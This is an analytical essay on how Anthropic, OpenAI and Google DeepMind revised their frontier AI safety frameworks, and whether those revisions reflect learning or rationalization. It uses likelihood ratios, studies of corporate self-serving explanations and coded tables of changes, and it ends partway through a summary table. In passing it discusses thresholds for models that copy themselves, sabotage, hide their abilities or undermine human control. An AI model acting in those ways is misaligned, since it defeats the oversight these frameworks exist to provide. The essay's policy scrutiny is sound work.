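Both sides accept the lesson that the science of evaluation is immature. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 100 on some scale of dangerous ability, and its tests are accurate to within 10 points. If it must add safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold, it has to act when a model scores 90. If it must add them only when it can show that a model is above the threshold, it can wait until a model scores 110.

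Now the company discovers that its tests are accurate only to within 30 points. It must act at 70 under the cautious rule but can wait until 130 under the permissive one. This makes one rule stricter and the other looser because they place the burden of proof differently, and no fact about the tests can settle where that burden should be.

Anthropic followed the cautious rule when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. In Version 3.0, it keeps those safeguards but makes no general promise to follow the rule for more dangerous abilities. Immature tests do not explain why doubt should favour caution in one case but not the other. Karnofsky explains the difference by how burdensome caution would be in each case.

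An even clearer example is OpenAI's statement in its framework that it treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. That lesson is sensible, but as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, the tests are meant to establish an upper bound. A company can get an upper bound by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much more a better test would find, but OpenAI did not mention such a buffer.

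OpenAI also moved some risks, including models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, to a list of research topics, partly because it needed more research to measure them. Mowshowitz replied that needing more research does not make a risk go away. He wanted OpenAI to make a rough judgement in the meantime and treat a suspected High capability as High.

Defenders can reasonably reply that a cautious rule becomes very burdensome when the tests are bad. It would apply to nearly every new model and stay in force until the science improved, which Karnofsky expects to take a long time. This is a good argument against very wide margins but a weaker one against moderate margins, which might even be easier for a company. The same essay on OpenAI argues that a company that won't delay its releases anyway would do better to keep a safety buffer than to rush all its testing before release.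 So the lesson that rushed tests are bad could lead to both less frequent testing and a stricter threshold.

### Outside judges and stronger laws

GovAI accepts Anthropic's view that no company can solve the problem alone, but thinks Anthropic could have done more. It could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level. GovAI writes that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" until it has outside reviewers. If no suitable ones exist yet, Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them.

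This is a better answer to Karnofsky than demanding the old promise back, because an outside judge can adapt to new evidence as easily as the company can. Stelling and colleagues similarly say that outside audits can hold companies to account even without firm public promises. At the time of their ratings, though, Anthropic's yearly outside review covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

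Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on published risk reports but worried about losing the thresholds. Without them, he told TIME, danger might rise so gradually that no single moment would set off an alarm. An outside reviewer would not fully solve this problem, because a reviewer also needs some idea of when to object.

Others think the lesson is a reason to seek legislation. If careful companies would lose too much by stopping alone, they should presumably want governments to make everyone stop. GovAI thinks Anthropic's lobbying has fallen short of what its own reasoning implies. I.M.J. McInnis, another commenter under Karnofsky's essay, objected to treating political will as if it were beyond anyone's control. McInnis wrote that Amodei could help create it by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

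Anthropic's defenders answer that the company has supported regulation, paid for political campaigning and opposed attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of California's law than the one that passed. But Mowshowitz thought the draft bill on Calvin's list was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

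Habryka draws the most radical conclusion, that if-then commitments have failed as a way of governing AI and that people who worked on them should instead push for laws that slow development directly, such as liability for harm or a halt to building data centres. Karnofsky disagrees, saying that he has seen almost no political appetite for slowing AI down, while testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards has changed how companies behave. Both are looking at the same disappointing three years, and the failure of one approach does not show that the other would have worked.

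### Promises that nobody would have kept

Defenders of both companies also reply that a promise doesn't protect anyone if nobody would keep it. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic broke important promises, but that admitting it openly was much better than quietly breaking them later. He also credits OpenAI with making very clear that its framework does not commit it to anything.

But a promise can have effects long before anyone has to keep it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, suggested that Anthropic's staff had used the company's promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have considered stricter laws. Thomas agreed that it had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the point about laws, saying the aim had been to test rules that governments could later adopt. If precise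 thresholds were a bad idea, he argued, it was better to find out before they became law. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does little for people who chose their jobs because of the promise.

Whether a company will keep a promise also depends partly on how much it would lose by breaking it. One commenter compared Anthropic's commitment to nuclear deterrence, where a threat to retaliate works only if others believe the country would carry it out even when doing so no longer helped. On this view, Anthropic could not judge its promise only by whether a pause would be a good idea at the time. Karnofsky would answer that he never saw a unilateral pause as the point of these policies.

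In its first framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company ignored that promise. Under the 2025 version, outside evaluation takes place if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it, which the essay calls "weaker but more honest". But OpenAI could have been just as honest by hiring the auditors it had promised.

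## What evidence could tell learning from rationalization

Nobody can observe whether Anthropic would still have dropped its promise if the past three years had brought clearer tests and more helpful governments. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies wrote and did, and most of that is consistent with both learning and rationalization.

### Likelihood ratios

An observation helps to decide between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures how much it helps, and is the observation's probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Even a striking observation is useless if this ratio is 1.

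Suppose a student arrives late for an exam and blames the train. Students delayed by a train might give this excuse 95% of the time, and students who overslept might give it 50% of the time. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, so the excuse is only slight evidence of a late train. A delay in the railway's records is better evidence. If the records contain one for 90% of the students delayed by a train but only 10% of those who overslept, the ratio is 9.

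People also start with different expectations. Bayes' theorem combines these with the evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A teacher who knows the student well might at first think oversleeping is three times as likely as a late train. After finding the delay in the records, she should think a late train is three times as likely as oversleeping, because 1/3 × 9 = 3. A more trusting teacher who started at even odds would end at 9 to 1 in favor of the late train. Similarly, two people can agree on how strongly a piece of evidence favors learning over rationalization and still disagree about how likely it is that Anthropic learned.

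### How companies explain good and bad years

Researchers have studied a similar problem for decades in letters to shareholders, where chief executives explain the year's results. *The Construction of Reality* (Hooghiemstra, 2003) reviews the early studies. Bettman and Weitz (1983) analysed 181 letters published in 1972 and 1974 and found that managers tended to credit good results to lasting, controllable causes inside the company and to blame bad results on temporary outside causes they could not control. Staw, McKechnie and Puffer (1983) found much the same in letters for 1977, from 87 companies by Hooghiemstra's count. Companies whose share price had fallen furthest before the report came out were the most inclined to blame outside causes.

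Chen (2012), in *Internal and External Attributions by Managers in Earnings Conference Calls*, found the same pattern in a much larger sample of 50,434 calls between managers and investors, using the chief executive's pronouns as a rough sign of who was getting the credit or blame. But according to Hooghiemstra, a study of 50 Belgian companies found the pattern only for good results. The companies took credit for those but blamed internal and external causes about equally for bad ones.

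In its February 2026 account, Anthropic credits its own policy with the successes and blames most of the disappointments on governments, other companies and an immature science of testing, which fits the pattern rather well. But an honest account would look similar if governments really were slow and the science was immature. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of rationalization until someone checks whether the outside causes were real.

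Researchers studying shareholder letters ran into the same difficulty. The motivational explanation of the pattern is that managers want to protect their reputation or self-image. The informational explanation is that managers plan for success, so they naturally connect success with their plans and, when it doesn't come, look for whatever got in the way. They may do this without any wish to flatter themselves.

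Bettman and Weitz tried to separate the two by comparing good and bad years. A good year for business offers fewer plausible outside causes for a bad result, so managers who are reasoning only from the information they have should cite such causes less often. According to Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and Luz (2010), in *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives*, the findings were mixed, with explanations of bad results fitting the informational account and explanations of good results fitting the motivational one better. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated the study with 208 reports from Singapore and found strong support for the informational account.

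Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self‐serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, took another approach, studying letters from 20 American gas and electricity companies. A regulator watches these companies closely and could easily spot an attempt to manage its impressions, so deliberate excuses should be rarer. They still found the usual self-serving pattern, which suggested to them that managers believed their own explanations.

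Tessarolo and colleagues found evidence less favorable to managers when they compared 49 Brazilian companies in a bad year, 2002, and a good one, 2003. Companies that did well in the good year blamed outside conditions for their setbacks about as often as companies that did well in the bad year. The sample was small, as they acknowledge, but the comparison is useful. If companies give an explanation equally often whether or not it fits the circumstances, an outsider can't learn anything about the circumstances from hearing it.

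The motivational and informational accounts may be compatible. Hooghiemstra quotes a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who suggested that motivation may be just "an initial trigger" for the ordinary reasoning that leads people to the conclusion they want. Such people still try to be rational and to justify their conclusions. A company could therefore rationalize in a careful essay full of true statements, written by people who believe every word. Neither the quality of the argument nor the sincerity of its writers is a good test of whether the company learned or rationalized.

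Admissions of fault are also less useful as evidence than they seem. Salancik and Meindl studied 18 companies' shareholder letters over 18 years. Managers of companies with unstable results accepted more responsibility than other managers for both failures and successes, and seemed reluctant to blame events beyond their control. Salancik and Meindl think these managers wanted to look in charge. Anthropic's 2024 list of its own lapses is evidence of candour, but a company that finds small mistakes and promises to fix them also looks competent.

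### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

A company can sincerely learn a false lesson. In the 1970s the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects its actions to meet the same goal, from double-loop learning, in which it revises the goal or the assumptions behind it. Anthropic's decision to track its compliance better after missing a testing deadline was single-loop learning. If it learned anything by dropping its unilateral commitment, that was double-loop learning.

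Double-loop learning is much harder to verify than single-loop learning. After a single-loop correction, outsiders can check whether the company now meets the old standard, but a company that changes the standard can look successful without having improved.

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes a further problem called superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results. In very bad times nothing an organisation tries will work, so it keeps changing its methods and each time feels that it has learned from the last failure. If no company policy could have persuaded the American government to regulate AI strictly in 2025, Anthropic's failure to persuade it would be little evidence of whether the old policy was well designed.

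Success can mislead in the same way. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, a study of American bank mergers, found that the more highly managers rated the success of their earlier acquisitions, the worse their next merger did. The effect was stronger among managers with more experience, but weaker among those who had varied experience and systematically wrote down what they had learned, which is a reason to publish retrospectives. Argyris and Schön report March's suggestion that superstitious learning appeals to managers because it supports their belief that they are in control.

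Levitt and March point out that disasters are especially hard to learn from when they are rare. Safety frameworks are an extreme case, since their purpose is to prevent catastrophes that have not happened. A company can learn a great deal about a safeguard's drawbacks from the engineers who build it and the customers it annoys, but it learns much less about what the safeguard prevents. Even an honest company might therefore collect more reasons to loosen its framework than to tighten it, and some of those reasons would be misleading.

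Critics and others arguing about Anthropic from outside are probably prone to biased explanations of failure too. Levitt and March write that leaders tend to blame failures on others or on outside forces, while their opponents inside an organisation tend to blame the leaders. Supporters of a policy also tend to think it failed because nobody pursued it vigorously enough.

### The five tests

The tests below look for observations that should differ depending on whether a company learned or rationalized. All of them can go wrong.

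| Test | If the company learned | If the company rationalized |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and timing | Its lessons tighten some rules and loosen others, and follow the evidence behind them | Its lessons mostly loosen rules, and appear when a rule is about to become costly |
| Outside foresight | It discovered things that it could hardly have known without running the framework | It knew of the problem from the start, but found it decisive only once the promise became a burden |
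| Checkability | It describes particular events and results that outsiders can confirm | It makes general claims that nobody could easily prove wrong |
| Convergence | Companies with similar evidence make similar changes, even if their interests differ | Companies with similar interests drop similar duties, even if their evidence differs |
| Later conduct | It applies the lesson even where doing so is expensive | It forgets the lesson once the old rule is gone, or loosens the new rule too |

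**Direction and timing.** *Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983) argues that organisations mostly act without much reflection and then create problems and successes to justify what they did. If a safety company worked like this, its lessons would tend to appear after its decisions and favour its interests. But an honest company would also mostly loosen its rules if the first drafts were too strict, and its discoveries may cluster just before a rule takes effect, because that is when people read it closely and work out how to follow it. A simple count of changes would also give a reworded definition the same weight as an abandoned promise.

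**Outside foresight.** If a critic warned in 2023 that thresholds would prove ambiguous, the ambiguity is probably real and not an excuse that Anthropic invented. But the warning also makes it less likely that Anthropic needed to run its policy for two years to discover the problem. A company can hear a warning and reasonably doubt it, so what it believed at the time matters more than whether a critic was right.

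Hindsight makes this test especially easy to get wrong. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and asked how likely various endings had been. People who were told that a particular ending had occurred rated it as more likely than did people who weren't told the outcome. Anyone who now knows that the thresholds were ambiguous will probably find the old warnings clearer and more numerous than they seemed at the time. The best protection is to read what people wrote in 2023, including the predictions that turned out to be wrong.

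Knowing the outcome can also change how people see earlier events. Rosenzweig (2007) describes a halo effect in business, in which people judge a company's less tangible qualities favorably when its profits are high and unfavorably when profits fall. A reader who sees version 3.0 as a betrayal may similarly see every earlier revision as preparation for it.

**Checkability.** Investors can check some excuses fairly well. In *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?*, Kimbrough and Wang (2014) studied a random sample of releases from 1999 to 2005. When a company blamed outside causes for disappointing earnings, investors reacted less negatively if many of its competitors also had bad news, and if its earnings usually moved with those of the industry. In the Smith School of Business's summary of the research (2014), Kimbrough advises managers to support their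 explanations with details that people can verify.

*The Blame Game* (Zhou, 2014) found that companies whose managers blamed outside factors more tended to have worse earnings news in the next quarter, and that investors had not fully allowed for this. Betting against these companies and on those that blamed outside factors least would have earned abnormal returns of up to 7% a year. If investors with money at stake can miss such a warning, readers of safety policies probably can too.

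Checkable claims can also mislead, because a company can look for a true, verifiable fact to justify a decision it made for other reasons. Some honest lessons also have to stay vague, because the details of a biological weapons test might help someone build a weapon. A detail that a company could not easily have found after the decision, such as an internal document dated before it, is better evidence than a detail that is only true.

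Agreement between companies that a problem exists is most informative where they had different interests or could not have copied each other. A problem that three companies discovered separately is probably real, but these companies read each other's frameworks and face many of the same commercial pressures. Levitt and March also warn that part of what an organisation learns from others may be its own earlier ideas repeated back to it.

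What a company does after revising its policy is useful evidence because the company explained the revision before it could know what it would later do. If Anthropic says that rushed tests are bad, it should presumably avoid rushing them even when that delays a big release. Still, a company may behave well only because a new law requires it to, and it may break a new promise for reasons unrelated to why it dropped the old one.

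### A worked example with invented numbers

The test of direction is the easiest to quantify. In an invented example, a company makes twelve changes to its framework, nine that loosen it and three that tighten it. All the probabilities that follow are also invented.

Suppose that a rationalizing company loosens a rule in 85% of its changes, and a learning company in 50%. Each loosening then multiplies the odds of rationalization by 0.85 ÷ 0.50, or 1.7. Each tightening multiplies them by 0.15 ÷ 0.50, or 0.3, so it takes more than two loosenings to cancel out one tightening. For the whole record the ratio is:

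(0.85 ÷ 0.50)⁹ × (0.15 ÷ 0.50)³ ≈ 3.2

The record is about 3.2 times as likely under rationalization as under learning. Someone who began at even odds would therefore put the probability of rationalization at about 76%, while someone who began at 20% would put it at about 44% and still think learning more likely.

Now suppose that the first draft was too strict, so that a learning company would loosen a rule in 70% of its changes. The ratio in favour of learning is then:

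(0.70 ÷ 0.85)⁹ × (0.30 ÷ 0.15)³ ≈ 1.4

The same twelve changes now favour learning by about 1.4 to 1. The result reverses once the assumed rate for a learning company rises above roughly 63%. Nobody knows the true rate, and argument can't settle whether it is 60% or 65%. People who trust the company will tend to assume, unlike those who distrust it, that its first draft was too strict, so a calculation like this can easily reproduce the opinion held by whoever does it.

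The best evidence about the right rate of loosening would date from before the revisions. If a developer said then that it had deliberately made its first framework stricter than it expected to need, a high rate of loosening would be unsurprising. If it said so only later, that claim would also need explaining, because it could itself be a rationalization.

Multiplying the ratios together also assumes that the company decided on each change independently. But companies publish their changes in batches, and one decision by senior leaders may lead to several changes in the text. If the twelve changes came from four decisions, each producing three changes in the same direction, the record would amount to three loosenings and one tightening. The ratio of 3.2 would fall to about 1.5, and the ratio of 1.4 to 1.1, so the count would hardly matter in either case.

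### When both are true

The same document can contain both learning and rationalization. Gong, Hao and Wang (2024) demonstrate this with company reports in *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?* They used software to count how often managers blamed the economy or their industry in 38,889 annual reports from 5,346 American companies. They then estimated how much of this blame to expect based on how closely each company's revenue had followed the economy and its industry. They called the expected part credible and the rest strategic.

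Both the credible and the strategic parts grew when profits fell. In bad years, managers mentioned outside causes more because those causes mattered, and apparently also more than the causes could justify. Only the strategic part was associated with a weaker link between the chief executive's pay and the company's performance, as one would expect if excuses worked on boards. The division is rough because the strategic part is whatever the model did not predict. The model explained only about a tenth of the variation on average, so some of what looks strategic is certainly noise.

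No comparable calculation exists for safety frameworks, but the same mixture is likely. Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy came partly from running tests, partly from watching politics and partly from doubts it had held since 2023. A single verdict on the whole document would average these reasons and describe none of them accurately. It makes more sense to judge each lesson separately, and to assess whether it is true separately from whether it caused the change.

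Learning and commercial pressure can both contribute to the same change. Imagine a manager who has known for a year that a rule is badly designed but does nothing about it until it threatens to delay a release. She would have kept the rule if it had worked well, but she would also have kept it, flaws and all, if it had not threatened the release. What she had learned about the rule gave her a reason to change it, and the commercial pressure determined when she acted.

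## Did the lessons loosen and tighten alike, and when did they arrive?

The three companies' revisions contain about 58 substantive changes. Of these, 28 loosened a framework, 18 tightened one and 12 are hard to classify. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each made many changes in both directions, while OpenAI mostly loosened its framework. Several important loosenings came shortly before the old rules would have taken effect.

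### The coding rule

As before, a loosening permits something the earlier text forbade or drops a duty, and a tightening does the reverse. A change is unclear if it does both, or if its effect depends on how the company later uses its judgement. Only the wording matters, so a loosening counts as one even if it is sensible, and a new duty counts as a tightening even if the company already met it.

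New headings, glossaries and clarifications do not count as loosening or tightening. For example, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it might pause even where it had not promised to, which it had always been free to do.

The tables mark a change as major if it affects a rule that could by itself hold back a dangerous model, require costly protection for one, or give people outside the management a formal part in checking decisions. A simple count would give a reporting deadline the same weight as a promise not to release a dangerous model. Another reader might split or combine some entries, so small differences in the totals mean little.

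### Anthropic

The table draws mainly on the change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For version 3.0, the largest revision, the log only refers readers to the announcement, so some of the February 2026 entries come from comparing version 2.2 (2025) with version 3.0 (2026).

| Date | Change | Anthropic's stated lesson | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Overall argument that a model is safely below a threshold, in place of tests specified in advance | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests keep changing | Unclear, major |
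| Oct 2024 | Six months between full rounds of testing, up from three | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing | Loosening |
| Oct 2024 | No fixed testing effort or sixfold safety margin | Methods go out of date, and nobody can yet predict the right margin | Loosening |
| Oct 2024 | Self-replication prompts more tests instead of stricter safeguards | At the level first chosen, it did not call for ASL-3 | Loosening, major |
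| Oct 2024 | New threshold for AI that significantly advances AI research | Progress could outrun the company's ability to test | Tightening, major |
| Oct 2024 | ASL-3 sets out results to achieve instead of specific safeguards | Safeguards need to adapt as understanding improves | Unclear, major |
| Oct 2024 | ASL-2 security no longer covers distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) or large-scale attacks | Models at this level are not yet dangerous enough | Loosening |
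| Oct 2024 | Access controls and monitoring replace intensive attack testing for internal and trusted users | Safeguards should suit the setting | Loosening, major |
| Oct 2024 | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with more internal criticism and expert advice | Decision-makers need to see all the evidence together | Tightening |
| Mar 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Clarifies when ASL-3 is not enough | Tightening, major |
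| Mar 2025 | AI research threshold split in two | Clarifies when ASL-3 is not enough | Unclear, major |
| Mar 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels | Loosening, major |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model barely affect the risk | Loosening, major |
| Feb 2026 | No general promise to hold back models whatever rivals do | If careful companies stop alone, careless ones set the pace | Loosening, major |
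| Feb 2026 | Threshold about opportunities for sabotage replaces the one about entry-level AI researchers | None in the log | Unclear, major |
| Feb 2026 | No threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons | None in the log | Loosening, major |
| Feb 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Outsiders should see the company's reasoning | Tightening, major |
| Feb 2026 | Public safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap | Public goals had helped get difficult work done | Tightening |
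| Apr and Jul 2026 | AI research threshold redefined twice | It should catch the start of rapid self-improvement | Unclear, major |
| Apr 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the log | Tightening, major |
| May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | It should follow the real threat more closely | Unclear, major |
| Jul 2026 | At least 200 employees see unredacted Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | A growing company must guard sensitive details more closely | Loosening |
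| Jul 2026 | Risk Reports can leave out the 30 days before publication | Late news made thorough reports harder to write | Loosening |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | None, though its previous report already did so | Tightening |

When Anthropic cites its experience of running the policy, that experience nearly always supports a looser rule. It found that testing every three months crowded out better testing, that fixed methods went out of date and that lists of controls were too rigid. It justifies its new thresholds and reports mostly with forecasts of what might go wrong or what might help. The main exception is the Roadmap, which it based on the old policy's success in pushing staff to do difficult work. An honest company could easily show this pattern too, because the drawbacks of safeguards are easier to see than their benefits.

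The first entry in the table is one of the hardest to code as loosening or tightening. Anthropic gave up tests specified in advance, which left it more freedom to explain away a bad score. But it had to argue that each model was safely below the threshold. In the first serious case, in May 2025, it could not make that argument for biological weapons, so it activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

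The threshold for novel weapons became stricter in one way and looser in another. In version 3.0, it covered models that could significantly help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. By version 3.4, it was stricter because the weapon needed only to be comparable to COVID-19. But it was looser because significant help was no longer enough, and the model had to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

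The AI research threshold is even harder to classify. Under version 3.0, a model reached it if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model can also reach it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The new version keeps the test of doubled progress but makes the comparison more demanding. The doubling must plausibly be due to automation, and it is measured against both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

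In July, Anthropic also settled a case that staff had been discussing, in which AI tools dramatically speed up progress but other causes slow it, so the overall pace stays steady. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend might simply continue. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but the decision also affects oversight, because Anthropic must get an outside review if a model crosses the threshold and the company has heavily redacted the public Risk Report.

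The same rule makes the narrower sharing of reports more important than it looks, because the policy relies partly on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much. Two hundred readers are probably enough for that, but Anthropic may find it easier to choose 200 people who won't object than to prevent objections from the whole company.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has published only one revision. The table compares the text of OpenAI (2023) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists twelve "key changes".

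| Change in April 2025 | OpenAI's stated lesson | On its list? | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two risk levels instead of four, and a new way to judge safeguards | The lower levels had no practical role, and the old way of judging safeguards was flawed | Yes | Unclear, major |
| Persuasion removed | It does not fit the criteria for severe harm and needs answers from society | Yes | Loosening, major |
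| Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to a research list | Nobody can study them fully without classified information | Yes | Loosening, major |
| Self-replication and long-range autonomy moved to the research list | The company does not yet understand the threats well enough | Yes | Loosening, major |
| Remaining thresholds redefined | None for the particular changes | No | Unclear, major |
| Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports | Leaders need them to make informed decisions | Yes | Tightening |
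| Particular safeguards for each threshold, some covering use inside the company | More capable models need more planning | Yes | Tightening, major |
| Research on models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards | These dangers need work now | Yes | Tightening |
| No general duty to test models fine-tuned for misuse | None | No | Loosening |
| No duty to test at every doubling of effective compute | None for this change | No | Loosening |
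| Outside evaluation when OpenAI thinks it necessary, in place of independent audits | None | No | Loosening, major |
| Yearly safety drills given lower priority | Continuous attack testing is more durable | Yes | Loosening |
| No continual search for unknown kinds of catastrophe | None | No | Loosening |
| No monthly risk report to leaders and the board | None | No | Loosening |
| Safeguards can fall if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | OpenAI's own safeguards would then reduce the risk less | Yes | Loosening, major |
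| Promise to publish test results for major releases | The public should know what frontier models can do | No | Tightening |

OpenAI's list omits five of the ten loosenings. It also omits one of the four tightenings and does not claim to be complete, so the omissions don't prove that anyone hid the loosenings. But the first framework required anyone inside OpenAI who proposed a change to summarise the evidence for and against it, and the published list gives short reasons for the changes and almost none against them.

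Steven Adler drew attention to the testing of fine-tuned models, which have extra training for a particular purpose. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions trained for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place, to learn the worst a model could do. Sixteen months later, it promised to test a version that rarely refuses, using its best settings and supporting software. In the later document, fine-tuning appears only as an example of what might be appropriate if OpenAI released a model's weights. The list describes this change as "more detail" about how the company draws out a model's abilities.

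OpenAI could argue that most attackers cannot retrain its models because they do not have the weights. It also treats letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that may require new tests. But a thief could retrain stolen weights, and a model that falls just short of a threshold in ordinary tests might cross it after extra training. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

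The same article could lead a reader to mistake new wording for a new permission. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards. But the medium limit in the first framework applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so both versions let OpenAI release a model that would be dangerous without safeguards if the safeguards were good enough.

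OpenAI did change how it would judge its safeguards. In 2023 it planned to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities on the model with safeguards in place. It later called this approach "flawed" and promised to examine each safeguard separately. This sounds like a genuine technical lesson, since a model that refuses test questions may appear safe even if a skilled attacker can get around its refusals.

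Some of the redefined thresholds became easier to reach and others harder. A model used to be Critical for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit serious flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Now it only has to do so in many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI judged in 2026 that Astra had met this definition, but under the older wording it could have argued that the model fell short. In AI research, the old Critical level included a model that could discover and confirm a doubling of computing efficiency by itself. The new level requires a superhuman researcher, or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months.

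Experts disagreed about the removal of persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that it looked like a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. An unnamed AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the problem, because persuasion is hard to test before release.

### Google DeepMind

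The table compares the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* with versions 2.0 (2025), 3.0 (2025) and 3.1 (2026).

| Date | Change | Google DeepMind's stated lesson | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Testing "regularly", in place of an aim to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | None | Loosening |
| Feb 2025 | If safeguards are not ready, the company "may" put work on hold, where before it would do so or take other steps to stay within its limits | None | Loosening, major |
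| Feb 2025 | Safety case for every misuse threshold | Every critical ability deserves a thorough process | Tightening, major |
| Feb 2025 | Recommended security level for each threshold | The strongest security should go where theft would do most harm | Tightening, major |
| Feb 2025 | Section on models that deliberately undermine human control | The field should prepare for the possibility | Tightening |
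| Feb 2025 | Autonomy threshold removed | The new section covers most of the danger | Unclear, major |
| Feb 2025 | One threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in place of two for biology | None | Unclear, major |
| Feb 2025 | Adopting the framework may depend on what rivals do | Some safeguards help society only if everyone adopts them | Loosening, major |
| Sep 2025 | That condition removed, but comparisons with rivals' models kept | None | Unclear, major |
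| Sep 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | The company's research had identified how AI manipulates people | Tightening, major |
| Sep 2025 | Safety cases for large internal uses of models that accelerate AI research | Such models may be harder to control | Tightening, major |
| Sep 2025 | No mention of putting development on hold | None | Loosening, major |
| Sep 2025 | Threshold for automated cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations removed | None | Loosening, major |
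| Sep 2025 | General wording in place of figures in two thresholds | None | Unclear |
| Apr 2026 | Tracked Capability Levels for weapons and for stealthy models | Significant risks can appear before severe ones | Tightening, major |
| Apr 2026 | Higher security standard for misuse thresholds | Models need protection from insiders and capable non-state groups | Tightening, major |
| Apr 2026 | Second threshold for models that undermine control removed | None | Loosening |
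| Apr 2026 | Some low-risk outside releases can skip the capability assessment | None | Loosening |

Google DeepMind gave no reason for six of its seven loosenings. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders cannot test whatever lessons lay behind these changes because the company never stated them.

Google DeepMind also did not advertise the changes that loosened its framework. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, listed three key updates that all made the framework stronger, but did not mention the vaguer testing schedule or the weaker wording about pausing work. The list of changes at the end of version 3.1 likewise leaves out the exemption for some low-risk releases, which is in a footnote.

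The weaker wording is a somewhat smaller change than it looks. The first version already let Google DeepMind either stop work on a model if safeguards weren't ready or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to make sure the model did not cross a threshold without them. The company also still requires approval of the safeguards before it releases a dangerous model to the public. The rules loosened most for development, because version 3.0 explicitly let the company keep developing a model before it had the safeguards needed for release.

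The tightening in version 3.0 is also easy to overstate. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, Google said it had gone beyond exploratory measures against misaligned models. But the framework's section on misalignment was still labelled exploratory and described as "illustrative only". The new duties were in the section on models that speed up AI research.

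Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision went further. The framework had described a model stealthy and aware enough to undermine human control only as an illustration, and the revision attached duties to that description. Once a model reaches that level, the company must periodically assess the risk and add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. A similar early level for weapons covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

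Google DeepMind's new security standard, Security Level 2+, starts from the second of RAND's five levels and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. This may include background checks, a team dedicated to insider threats and security staff on call at all hours. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard. The two standards are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind can decide that a lower level of security is adequate. Still, Google DeepMind, whose models are similar to Anthropic's, evidently thought there were enough insiders to worry about.

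*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes both main changes. But the writer thinks that the early level for stealthy models is too vague and that the framework does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. The new governance section does not specify who can block a release.

These are the best examples of tightening in the record, because they apply to less dangerous models than before and will probably cost money. They are weaker evidence of learning, because the company said what the new rules were for but did not describe any experience that led to them. It also uses this framework to meet legal requirements, for which Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents, so lawyers may have had as much influence as evaluators. But version 3.1 was the only update without a press release, which suggests that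 the company did not tighten its rules mainly for publicity.

### Counting and weighing

| Company | Loosenings (major) | Tightenings (major) | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 (6) | 7 (4) | 6 |
| OpenAI | 10 (5) | 4 (1) | 2 |
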